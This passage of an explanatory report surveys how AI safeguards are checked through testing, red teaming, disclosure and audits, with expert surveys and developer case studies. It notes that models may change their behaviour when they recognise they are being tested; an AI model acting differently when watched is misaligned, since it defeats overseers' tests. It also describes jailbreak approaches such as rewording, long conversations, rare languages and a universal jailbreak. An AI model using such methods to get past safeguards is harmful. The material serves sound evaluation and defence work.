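# Audits, Transparency, Testing and Red Teaming: What Is Agreed and What Is Known About AI Safeguards

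## What the four measures are and what it means for one to work

An AI safeguard is a measure that directly prevents or limits harm from an AI system. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have several. Their developers train the model to refuse certain requests, block dangerous questions or answers with filters (often smaller models called "classifiers"), and reserve some abilities for vetted users. Outsiders find it hard to tell how well these safeguards work, and sometimes the developers do too. Most proposals for finding out rely on four measures: testing the system, attacking it on purpose (red teaming), publishing information about it, and auditing it or the company that built it. Experts, governments and companies broadly favour all four, but disagree about which should come first, how to do each one properly, and whether any of them makes harm less likely.

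Testing, red teaming, disclosure and audits are checks rather than safeguards. They produce information about an AI system or its developer, and any safety benefit depends on how people act on it. Similarly, a fire inspector can report that a fire door sticks, but the building is no safer until the owner fixes it.

Much of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the state of the art. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art.

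### The four checks and their names

Testing is the broadest of the four measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, defines a model evaluation as any process that measures how a model performs on a particular task. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. Other tests check whether the model's refusals and filters work. In an uplift trial, researchers compare the results of two groups of people who attempt a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, one with AI help and one without.

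According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer and colleagues, the US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s for people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour against a blue team that represented the United States. Cybersecurity specialists borrowed the term, and in AI it now means testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system fail. Unlike a benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored tasks, a red team can change its approach when an attack fails. Feffer and colleagues propose that organisers decide beforehand which system to attack, what threat the exercise represents, what weakness to look for, what counts as success, and who is on the team.

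Disclosure means publication. Brundage and colleagues use "transparency" only for information that anyone can read, though some people also use it for private reporting to a regulator.

An audit is a structured examination, by a qualified party, of whether claims are true or standards are met. The auditor may be an internal department or a third party, meaning one that is neither the developer nor its customer. Brundage and colleagues want third-party auditors to have extensive non-public information, including training records, board minutes and interviews with staff, and they grade audits by how much confidence the results deserve. In an embedded assessment, third-party reviewers work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee.

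Usage in the field is much looser than this. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found people using "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls any formalised evaluation of a model an audit, so a benchmark that an outsider runs through the public interface could count as one. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools, in which the auditor measures one specified kind of bias.

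"Red teaming" is used just as loosely. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) says that what counts as AI red teaming "remains fuzzy". Among the practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), those at outsourcing firms described it as simulating attacks to find technical risks, while a risk-management expert likened it to content moderation done in advance. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) extends the term to a company's development processes, organisation and incentives, which many others would consider an auditor's job. In a talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), Bogen warned that a law can require "red teaming" or "auditing" without anyone having decided what it should achieve, and that companies can then comply by ticking boxes.

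A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. It consists largely of if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make and use biological weapons, the developer will tighten security, control access and monitor use in real time. Sixteen developers pledged at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks. The frameworks differ in their thresholds and in what follows when a model crosses one. In the OpenAI version that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises, a "High" rating calls for safeguards and a "Critical" rating calls for a halt to further development until specified protections are in place. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers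 a model for life-science research, reports biological capability tests in one part and safeguards, such as restricting access to trusted users, in another.

### One claim, four checks

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot's safeguards stop a novice from getting help with a dangerous pathogen. That is several claims, about a particular version of the chatbot, layers of safeguards, a person without training, and what counts as help.

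A tester would probably begin with the safeguards off, since a refusal means little if the model couldn't have given dangerous help anyway. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests that followed this approach. OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of its flagship model three weeks before the public release. With the filters disabled, the model scored about 61% on a test of virology knowledge, excluding questions it refused, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio also asked the variants for help evading the security screening of DNA orders. Every variant with full production safeguards refused all of these requests, while a variant without the filters, protected only by the model's own training, refused 2.1%.

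After all this, the tester would still need an uplift trial to find out whether a novice could turn correct answers into a working procedure. The scores may also change over time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test of 542 biology prompts to which the same model can respond differently on different days. One Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57% in early November 2026. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also change its behaviour.

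A red team would look for a way round the refusals, by rewording the request or spreading it over a long conversation. Gray Swan, a company that collects attacks through public competitions, reports the results as the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts that chance at 6.2% for biological weapons. If attempts succeeded independently of one another, someone who made ten would have about a 47% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.938¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and a company may ban the user before the tenth, so the calculation only illustrates how quickly a small chance can grow with repeated attempts.

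The red team would also leave much unanswered. Its members are more skilled than a novice, who might never think of the attack that worked, and the text they extract from the model may be wrong or useless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that failing to find a successful attack does not prove that none exists, and that results depend on the team's members, their instructions and the number of rounds of attack.

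A published report would let people outside the company examine the claim. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), for instance, draws on that card to report that OpenAI tested whether the model predicts the outcome of biology experiments, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Outsiders can argue about whether that is the right thing to measure, but they cannot confirm the numbers or see which tests the company left out. Reports also tend to include little detail about the circumstances of testing. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they covered various topics, using a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had examined, 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how the company had chosen and paid them.

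An auditor would check whether the safeguards run everywhere the company claims they do. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers never saw the conversations that the filters would have flagged. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of those came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming exercises.

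Anyone testing the public chatbot during those months would have correctly found that its filters were working. An auditor with access to configuration records might have noticed the gap, but only if the audit covered contractors. Even an auditor who confirmed that every filter ran everywhere would have learned only that the company does what it claims to do. Testers and red teams would still have to determine whether the filters are good enough to stop the novice. Brundage and colleagues also caution that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

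### From a finding to less harm

For a check to reduce harm by exposing a problem, five things have to happen in turn:

- Finding: the people doing the check discover a real problem.
- Reporting: someone with the authority to act learns of it.
- Decision: that person changes course, for example by ordering a repair, delaying a release or restricting access.
- Repair: the change works, and goes on working.
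- Effect: less harm occurs than would have occurred otherwise.

The GPT-6.2 case is unusually easy to follow through these steps because SecureBio published the dates. Its evaluators got access on October 26, 2026 and delivered preliminary findings, including the 2.1% refusal rate, on October 30. On November 6 they received updated variants, and the one with filters disabled now refused every request in the same test. OpenAI released the model on November 17. So the finding reached the developer, the developer acted on it, and the repair passed a retest, but the repair's effect outside the test is unknown. The production filters had been blocking these requests all along, and the weak refusals would have mattered only if an attacker had got past the filters or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted user. SecureBio sensibly considers the extra layer important for that reason, but the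 test doesn't measure how often either situation would have arisen.

Other checks fail earlier because they don't find the problem, as when Anthropic's contractor gap went undetected for eleven months. Bogen has seen audits and evaluations identify a problem that the developer then brushed aside, with a response like "that's interesting, but we're going to move forward", and recommends agreeing on the consequences of a result before anyone runs the test. *AI auditing* (2024), a review by Birhane and colleagues, found that auditors rarely present their findings with demands for concrete systemic change. A repair can also be too narrow. For example, developers may teach a model to refuse the requests that a red team reported, while the same requests still succeed in a language that was uncommon in its training data.

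Even a legally binding decision can leave it unclear whether a company changed its practices and whether people became safer. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives the example of the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which fined TikTok for improper use of children's data. The fine shows that the regulator acted, but we would have to look at what TikTok did afterwards to know whether children's data became safer. The paper also warns of "audit-washing", in which a company uses an audit to create an impression of accountability. Such an audit could do harm by making people trust a system more than they should.

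A check can reduce harm in one way that doesn't depend on finding a problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer that expects outside reviewers may put more work into its safeguards beforehand. The reviewers then find little, and their report looks the same as one from a check that changed nothing.

### Four grades of evidence

Claims that one of these measures "works" may rest on very different kinds of evidence. The most common is expert opinion. For example, biosecurity specialists recommend testing whether models can help users with pathogens before the models are released. They may have good reasons, drawn from other industries or from experience with earlier models, but a recommendation is a judgement about what would help and doesn't show that anything has.

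A stronger grade of evidence proves that someone carried the measure out, but doesn't show whether it found anything. Examples are a system card that lists biological tests and a count of companies with safety frameworks.

The next level up is proof that a check found or fixed faults. Examples include SecureBio's retest and the cases cited by Brundage and colleagues in which two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, identified safety issues during pre-release testing and developers then dealt with them. Anthropic, which gave both bodies access to its systems at various stages of development, wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that their feedback helps it improve its security. Anthropic is an interested party, but it is also best placed to know whether the feedback helps.

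Outcome evidence is evidence that a measure reduced actual harm or failures. Records of real misuse come closest to it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to estimate uplift, meaning how much more harm people did with AI than they would have done without it. According to ABC7's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), the company also said it had blocked efforts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. A blocked attempt is evidence of how a safeguard performs with real users, which no laboratory test provides. However, it does not show whether the person would otherwise have succeeded, or whether testing, red teaming, transparency or audits had improved the safeguard.

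To credit a check with the result, researchers would need to compare similar systems with and without the check, or the same system before and after, and count what went wrong in each case. Counting is difficult for the pathogen claim because attacks with engineered pathogens are so rare that a year without one would be likely even without any checks. Researchers would have to count something more frequent instead, such as how often real users with bad intentions obtain the help they ask for. Developers hold most of the data for that, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the lack of incident reporting and monitoring as a reason it is difficult to assess how well current practices reduce risk.

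## Where experts, governments and companies agree

In two surveys, from 2023 and 2024, large majorities of experts said AI developers should test models before release and let outsiders examine them. Many governments and companies have endorsed similar measures. There is less agreement on which tests to run, how much outsiders may see, what result counts as a pass, and who can stop a release.

### Two surveys of experts

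In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts to rate 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. They used the term for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which aim to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied, rating each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

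The 50 statements scored 1.39 on average. Risk assessment before release and tests for dangerous capabilities each scored 1.9, while third-party model audits and external red teaming each scored 1.8. For each of these four, 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat. Third-party audits of a company's governance scored 1.3, and the researchers suggest this may be because fewer people know of them. Respondents supported publication less strongly than testing. Publishing the results of internal risk assessments ranked 22nd and publishing those of outside scrutiny ranked 24th, although under both statements a company could withhold anything proprietary or dangerous.

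About half of the respondents worked at the labs, and they supported the list as a whole more strongly (1.54) than respondents from academia (1.16) or civil society (1.36), so support did not come only from outsiders. But the researchers chose people with a record in AI safety and governance, and they acknowledge a probable bias towards experts they already knew. Among the respondents who agreed to be named, eleven gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation and one gave Anthropic. Respondents gave their own views, which their employers may not share.

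Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked experts how effectively 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk drawn from the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They approached 303 experts and received 76 complete responses. Incident reporting had the most support, at 70% to 91% depending on the risk. Respondents also picked the ten measures they thought would work best in combination, and almost two-thirds included third-party audits before release.

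| Measure | Schuett and colleagues: average score, −2 to 2 | Uuk and colleagues: share agreeing, from the least to the most favourable of four risks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 1.9 | 70–86% |
| Third-party model audits before release | 1.8 | 62–87% |
| External red teaming before release | 1.8 | not a separate item |
| Incident reporting | 1.7 | 70–91% |
| Halting when a model proves too dangerous | 1.6 | 51–78% |
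| Third-party audits of governance | 1.3 | not a separate item |

The two columns measure different things. An expert may believe that a company should commission an audit as good practice and still doubt that the audit would do much about discrimination or election interference.

### Opinions about ideal versions

Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This usefully separates the merit of a measure from the chance that it will be carried out badly, but it also means that the 87% for third-party audits applies to audits under conditions that real ones may not meet. Several respondents objected to how much they were asked to assume, and the researchers accept that the survey may overstate the practical effect of some measures. They add that agreement is not endorsement,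 since the survey largely left out cost and a respondent could expect a measure to reduce a risk but still oppose it as too expensive or too slow.

Only six respondents (7.9%) came from industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited, so the survey included few of the people who would have to carry out the measures. 2% of respondents rated third-party audits as infeasible, but the question was only about whether the science was mature enough, not whether a company could find the staff, protect its secrets or spare the weeks before a launch. However, lab employees in the 2023 survey were more enthusiastic than everyone else, so a larger industry share might not have lowered the scores.

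The 2023 statements were also vague. One was that labs should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected", with no definition of "sufficiently". Someone who wants audits now and someone who wants them only when AGI is close could both have chosen "strongly agree" on audits. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, but they consider this "a feature, not a bug", because they wanted to find common ground that others could build on. They leave the "why", "how" and "when" of each practice open.

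In the 2024 survey, "third-party audit" meant an outside assessment of a model's safety before release, with technical access such as the ability to retrain the model on extra data. This is close to what most people would call third-party testing, and much narrower than the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, which also examine the company itself. The nearest equivalent to these broader audits in the 2023 survey is the governance audit, which scored 1.3. Together, the surveys show strong support for having outsiders test models and weaker support for having them inspect companies.

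In both surveys, incident reporting meant telling governments, other developers or similar parties about accidents and near misses, so its high scores do not show that respondents supported telling the public.

### What governments and companies have signed

Governments and companies list much the same safeguards as the experts. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). By December of that year, more than two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, and for the most advanced models it covers evaluation, risk mitigation, information security and the reporting of serious incidents. Seventeen Chinese companies made safety pledges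 through an industry alliance in December 2024, and China's government published a second version of its safety governance framework in 2025. At least 20 developers have described their risk management in public reports under a G7 scheme. Some of these measures are now law, mainly as disclosure requirements in the EU, South Korea and California.

Very different political systems have arrived at similar lists of measures, but a signature is weaker evidence that the measures work than proof that a company carried them out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there is limited evidence that AI risk management works in practice, and that the effect of safety frameworks in particular is uncertain. Outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little about them, and no standardised external audit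 exists. One study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some much better than others.

The findings on technical safeguards are more mixed. Attacks designed to get harmful answers out of models have become less successful, and filters on a model's inputs and outputs are among the more effective protections. But users can still sometimes get a harmful answer by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps. Bengio and colleagues also find little evidence on how well safeguards work across the many ways people use AI systems in practice, and note that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards.

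Scientists have written down their own agreement in the *Singapore Consensus*, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published in July 2026 after a meeting in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part. The contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and from government bodies including the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office. Getting these people to agree on anything is an achievement, but the document covers research priorities and leaves policy aside. It names five directions that matter for every kind of risk:

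- agreed thresholds for how much risk is acceptable
- secure facilities in which third parties can evaluate models
- safety of the whole organisation, including how staff escalate concerns
- shared incident reporting
- hardware that lets a company or state prove it is keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets

The contributors agree that the field needs common thresholds and good facilities for outside evaluation. By listing these on a research agenda, they also acknowledge that the field doesn't have them yet. They think existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

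### Defence in depth

The most widely shared technical idea is defence in depth, which means layering several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Bengio and colleagues compare it to how societies limit infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing are all imperfect, but together they prevent many more infections than any one of them alone. The layers are usually pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where harm gets through only if the holes line up.

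The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) divides the layers of safeguards by stage. For example, a user might want help with a dangerous pathogen. In the first layer, the developer trains the model to refuse, or removes the relevant material from its training data so that it has little to offer. In the second, filters block the request or the answer. In the third, monitoring after release may reveal a pattern of misuse that no single conversation would show. The last layer lies outside the AI company and includes anything that helps society resist or recover from harm, such as controls on the materials an attacker would need to buy.

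Experts, governments and companies favour layering safeguards because every known safeguard lets some attacks through. According to developers' own figures, skilled attackers given ten attempts could get past the safeguards of models released in 2024 and 2025 about half of the time. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial systems. The success rate of attacks has been falling, but the Singapore Consensus still describes the leading models of mid-2026 as persistently vulnerable.

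How much protection a second safeguard adds depends on whether it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose that one dangerous request in ten gets past a model's refusal training, and that one in ten gets past a separate filter. If the failures are unrelated, only one request in a hundred gets past both (0.1 × 0.1). But a request written in code or in a rare language might get past both for the same reason. If every request that gets past the refusal training also gets past the filter, one in ten still gets through and the filter adds nothing. The number of safeguards a company uses is therefore a poor measure of how safe its system is. Testers and red teams have to attack the safeguards both separately and together to find the weaknesses.

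Layering also works better against accidents, malfunctions and deliberate misuse than against diffuse social effects such as job losses. It is less effective for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Users can run these models without the developer's filters and monitoring, leaving only the effects of training and society's wider defences. The Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Partly for that reason, and partly because misuse had grown over the previous year, the 2026 edition made societal resilience a main heading. The contributors now assume in their planning that prevention will sometimes fail.

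### The risk experts expect to remain

In a much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts how much danger would remain if governments and companies made a reasonable effort. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' ratings and reasons. The study ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds.

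The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating only those within their own expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to, for example, democratic institutions. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new AI-specific protections, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make practical and cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

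The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, only five were above 10%, but none was below 5%. The average estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, dropped from 21.5% to about 12%. The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks dropped from 21% to about 12%, and the one for reckless competition between developers from 16.6% to about 7%.

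We shouldn't read these figures as forecasts. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and forecasting research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled generalist forecasters do. A loss of $100 billion is also a much lower threshold than a million deaths, and different experts may have had different kinds of catastrophe in mind. The change between the scenarios is probably more informative than the level in either one, because the same people used the same scale for both. They expected mitigation to reduce the worst risks considerably but leave roughly half of the danger. But Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk that starts high has further to fall, so a large drop doesn't prove that the experts thought the risk was easy to reduce.

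The study also doesn't show which measures the experts expected to reduce the risks. The researchers did not ask which mitigations would work, and they propose a separate Delphi study to find out. They kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short on purpose, so respondents may have pictured quite different sets of measures, with or without audits. Three of the five risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm, the concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment. Red teaming would do little about these, and the researchers assign the last two largely to competition policy, labour protections and other kinds of governance.

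### Where the agreement stops

Red teaming has wide support, but people do not agree on what it involves. In December 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing for people from universities, government and companies. CSET (2025) reported that participants acknowledged there were no best practices for red teaming. They generally agreed that it involves acting as an adversary, but some practitioners disputed even that. CSET also warned that people tend to hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe, when the exercise offers only a snapshot of what can happen under particular conditions.

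CSET suggested that red teams always attack a version of the model without safeguards alongside the protected one, to see what the safeguards contribute. Some evaluators already do this, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2. CSET also suggested that red teams measure how much an attacker has to change a successful prompt to make it work on the next version of a model, and that a standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collect and publish good practice.

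Guidance published since the workshop, including the EU's code and several sets of guidelines for red teaming, has not settled the matter. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited research that questions whether red teaming gives reliable and reproducible results. Five months later the Singapore Consensus called AI auditing "still immature", with open questions about how to scope, perform and report an audit. It also urged evaluators to record basics such as the system version, the task, the success criteria, and how they tried to draw out the model's abilities. Two teams told to red team the same model could still attack different things for different lengths of time, and both could claim to have followed their instructions.

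The Singapore Consensus reports solid academic agreement that evaluators can examine a system more thoroughly with deeper access to the model and the company, and that secure facilities can reduce the risk of leaks. Ideally, evaluators would never see the model's parameters, and the developer would never learn exactly which tests they ran. But nobody has settled what level of access each kind of evaluation requires, and companies have not implemented everything that is already technically possible. In the 2023 survey, the statement that labs should give independent researchers even basic access to released models through a programming interface scored only 1.2.

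Companies also have no common standard for when a model is safe enough to release. In the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare, which date from 2025 or before, Meta says it will not release a model that it rates as "high" risk, while OpenAI uses "high" for a level at which it requires safeguards and security controls. Nvidia requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from a business unit's leader at its second-highest level, and approval from an independent committee at its highest. xAI bases its thresholds on public benchmark scores. Because the companies define levels such as "high" differently, similar test results could stop a release at one company and only add paperwork at another. AI frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that aviation and nuclear regulators use. Some developers have also revised their frameworks after a model crossed an earlier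 threshold.

Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate a developer's decision, before release, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The experts in the Delphi study gave primary responsibility for most risks to both the developers of general-purpose AI and the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them. This leaves open whose judgement should prevail when a company wants to release a model and a regulator objects.

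The older surveys suggest that people from different sectors may answer differently. Schuett and colleagues asked whether labs should notify a government before deploying a powerful model. Academics' average score was 1.5, and lab employees' was 0.5. Lab employees also gave less support to pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear, at 1.4 compared with 1.9 for everyone else. With groups this small, neither difference was statistically significant. In the 2024 survey, agreement with danger thresholds that are set by an outside body and force an immediate halt was as low as 51%, depending on the risk, while agreement with risk assessment before release was at least 70% for every risk.

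## The case for testing and red teaming before release

People who put testing first argue that nobody can tell what an AI model can do without running it. A model's abilities emerge from training on enormous amounts of data, not from code that engineers write line by line, and users can extend them after release in ways the developer didn't foresee. A company's policies and design documents may show that it works carefully, but a careful company can still build a model that helps people make weapons.

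Their other argument is that a company needs test results to decide whether to release a model, restrict it or hold it back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, describes capability assessments as checks for any of the abilities listed in advance in a safety framework. The results inform what the company does next.

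The US government has had to make release decisions without agreed tests. In June 2026 it froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hoping to avoid a similar freeze, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Officials also made a request about Anthropic's Mythos model that the company could in theory have ignored. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that they had no specific authority to block a release and no concrete thresholds for doing so.

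### A capability evaluation, step by step

The UK AI Security Institute explained how it tests models in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The institute begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how they might do it, and what the AI system would contribute.

If evaluators are worried about an inexperienced criminal breaking into a hospital's computers, they should use prompts that such a person would write. The institute suggests taking these from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. The tests should also cover every stage of the attack, because the institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cyber work to another. A low score in one area doesn't show that the model would be little help in the others.

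The evaluators can't have a model attack a real hospital, so they use a harmless substitute task and ask specialists whether success at it indicates the dangerous ability. The cheapest tests are sets of automatically graded questions. More demanding tests have the model work as an agent, using software tools over many steps. The institute often sets "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must find something hidden in a target computer system. Uplift trials are too slow and expensive to run for every risk, but they show what level of ability should cause concern, and evaluators can then track that ability with cheaper tests.

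The next step is elicitation, which means trying to draw out the model's full ability. A model that fails at first may succeed with better instructions, extra training on similar tasks, internet access, or software that lets it retry failed steps. An attacker could add some of these after release, so a test without them may make the model look safer than it is. A larger computing budget can also improve results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK cyber exercise in which evaluators raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget, so even that score was a lower bound on what the model could do.

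People disagree about how much effort testers should put in. *AI #172*, a 2026 newsletter issue, argues that safety testers should keep adding computing power until more brings little benefit. It also quotes researcher Noam Brown's proposal that labs plot scores against tokens, cost or time, so readers can see whether performance has levelled off. The AI Security Institute matches its effort to the threat, doing more specialised work when the concern is a motivated, well-resourced attacker. It also uses different tasks for elicitation and for the final test, because tuning a model on the test itself would exaggerate its ability.

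A capture-the-flag challenge is easy to score, because the agent either finds the flag or doesn't. For open-ended answers, specialists write a marking guide, another model applies it, and evaluators compare its marks with those of human experts. Partial marks help show how close a model is to an ability it doesn't yet have. Every score needs a baseline, such as the performance of novices, experts or earlier models. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion, since novices with internet access, plenty of time and an incentive to try hard will do better than those without.

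The threshold is the result that counts as dangerous. The institute aims to define it, and the action that should follow, before testing. It already writes and reviews its methods and a draft of its report before it receives the model. It does this mainly to save time when a launch is close, but doing so also makes it harder to change the threshold after seeing the score. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds the safeguards its framework requires, such as filters on cyber requests or access limited to vetted users.

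Testing before release has to fit into the weeks before a launch. The institute planned to start with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including checks and reporting. A worrying result would lead to another one or two weeks of manual work. A serious result would lead to full expert red teaming and possibly an uplift trial, which can take several more weeks. SecureBio had three weeks with GPT-6.2, which is too short for the whole sequence. The institute has considered doing most of the work on earlier "proxy" models that resemble the final one, but it is still unclear how close the resemblance has to be.

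### Results before and after safeguards

Testing a model with its safeguards shows what a user can get from the product today, while testing it without them shows how much harm could follow if they failed or someone removed them.

Imagine two models. Without safeguards, model A correctly answers 10% of a set of dangerous questions and model B answers 80%. With safeguards, both answer 5%. B would be far more dangerous if someone stole both models or found a way past their safeguards, but testing only the finished products would not reveal this difference. B's developer therefore has to keep its safeguards working every day, while A's developer could manage with much less protection. Someone who tested only the unprotected models might wrongly conclude that nobody should ever release B, even with safeguards that worked well.

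*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper, reviews what leading companies disclosed about their safety tests. It finds that they rarely tested models both before and after adding safeguards, had no standard methods, and often reported results too vaguely to inform policy. The paper recommends requiring companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies.

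Testing a model "before safeguards" can mean several things. An evaluator who turns off a model's filters is still testing a model trained to refuse, and its refusals may hide its capabilities. The AI Security Institute therefore asks developers for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, as well as the version they plan to release. It also wants to switch the other safeguards on and off. Evaluators can compare the combinations, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2, to see how much each safeguard contributes.

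### A red-team exercise from scope to retest

The organisers of a red-team exercise first decide which version of the system to test, which safeguards will be in place and which outcomes would count as a failure. The AI Security Institute gives its experts two kinds of brief. In one, they check whether the model will help with the known steps of a particular scenario, such as a specific crime. In the other, they start with a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and explore how far the model can get. The detailed brief makes it easier to compare models, while the broad one is more likely to reveal a problem that nobody anticipated.

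The organisers of a red-teaming exercise decide which adversary the team represents. When safeguards are meant to stop experts, OpenAI recommends testing them with the strongest attack an expert could mount within a defined budget, including any software the expert might build. A test that uses only simple prompts does not show whether the safeguards would withstand stronger attacks. A team with much more time and money than any real attacker can make a weakness seem more likely or more serious than it is.

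Technical discussions with the developer's staff help a team find more in a short time, but most attackers don't have that help, so the report should state what the team knew. The institute also wants developers to guarantee that they won't log its tests. Otherwise a company could train its model to refuse those prompts, and the next round of tests would show an improvement that didn't extend to other attacks.

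Effort means the hours, attempts and money the team can spend. Expert red teaming takes so much skilled labour that the institute usually tests each scenario only once, so a failure to break the safeguards is weak evidence that they are strong. When its experts tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, they found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past a system's safeguards on many different requests. It worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided for the test, including when the model was acting as an agent. The experts had used Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, to build software that strengthened the attack.

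The team then rates the severity of each finding. A sensible rating depends on what the attacker obtained, how many kinds of request the attack works on, and how much it costs. A universal jailbreak is more serious than a trick that works on one question. OpenAI suggests that evaluators report the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. At $2 an attempt, even an attack that succeeds only once in 50 attempts would cost about $100 per success (2 ÷ 0.02), which almost any attacker could afford.

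The developer can respond by retraining the model, adding a filter, restricting who can use it or delaying the release. The red team should then repeat the original attack and try variations on it, in case the fix is too narrow. Running ordinary requests through the system can also show whether a filter blocks legitimate users, such as hospital security staff, along with criminals.

### What OpenAI says makes an outside test valid

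OpenAI published its playbook on May 29, 2026, partly because the older way of testing models, in which an evaluator asked a chatbot a question and judged the answer, was no longer adequate. Current models carry out long tasks, and their success depends partly on the "harness", the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it recover from mistakes. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's cyber exercises when its harness condensed earlier work so that the important details stayed available. An evaluator whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated the model.

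OpenAI wants evaluators to state what kind of claim they are testing, because the right setup depends on it:
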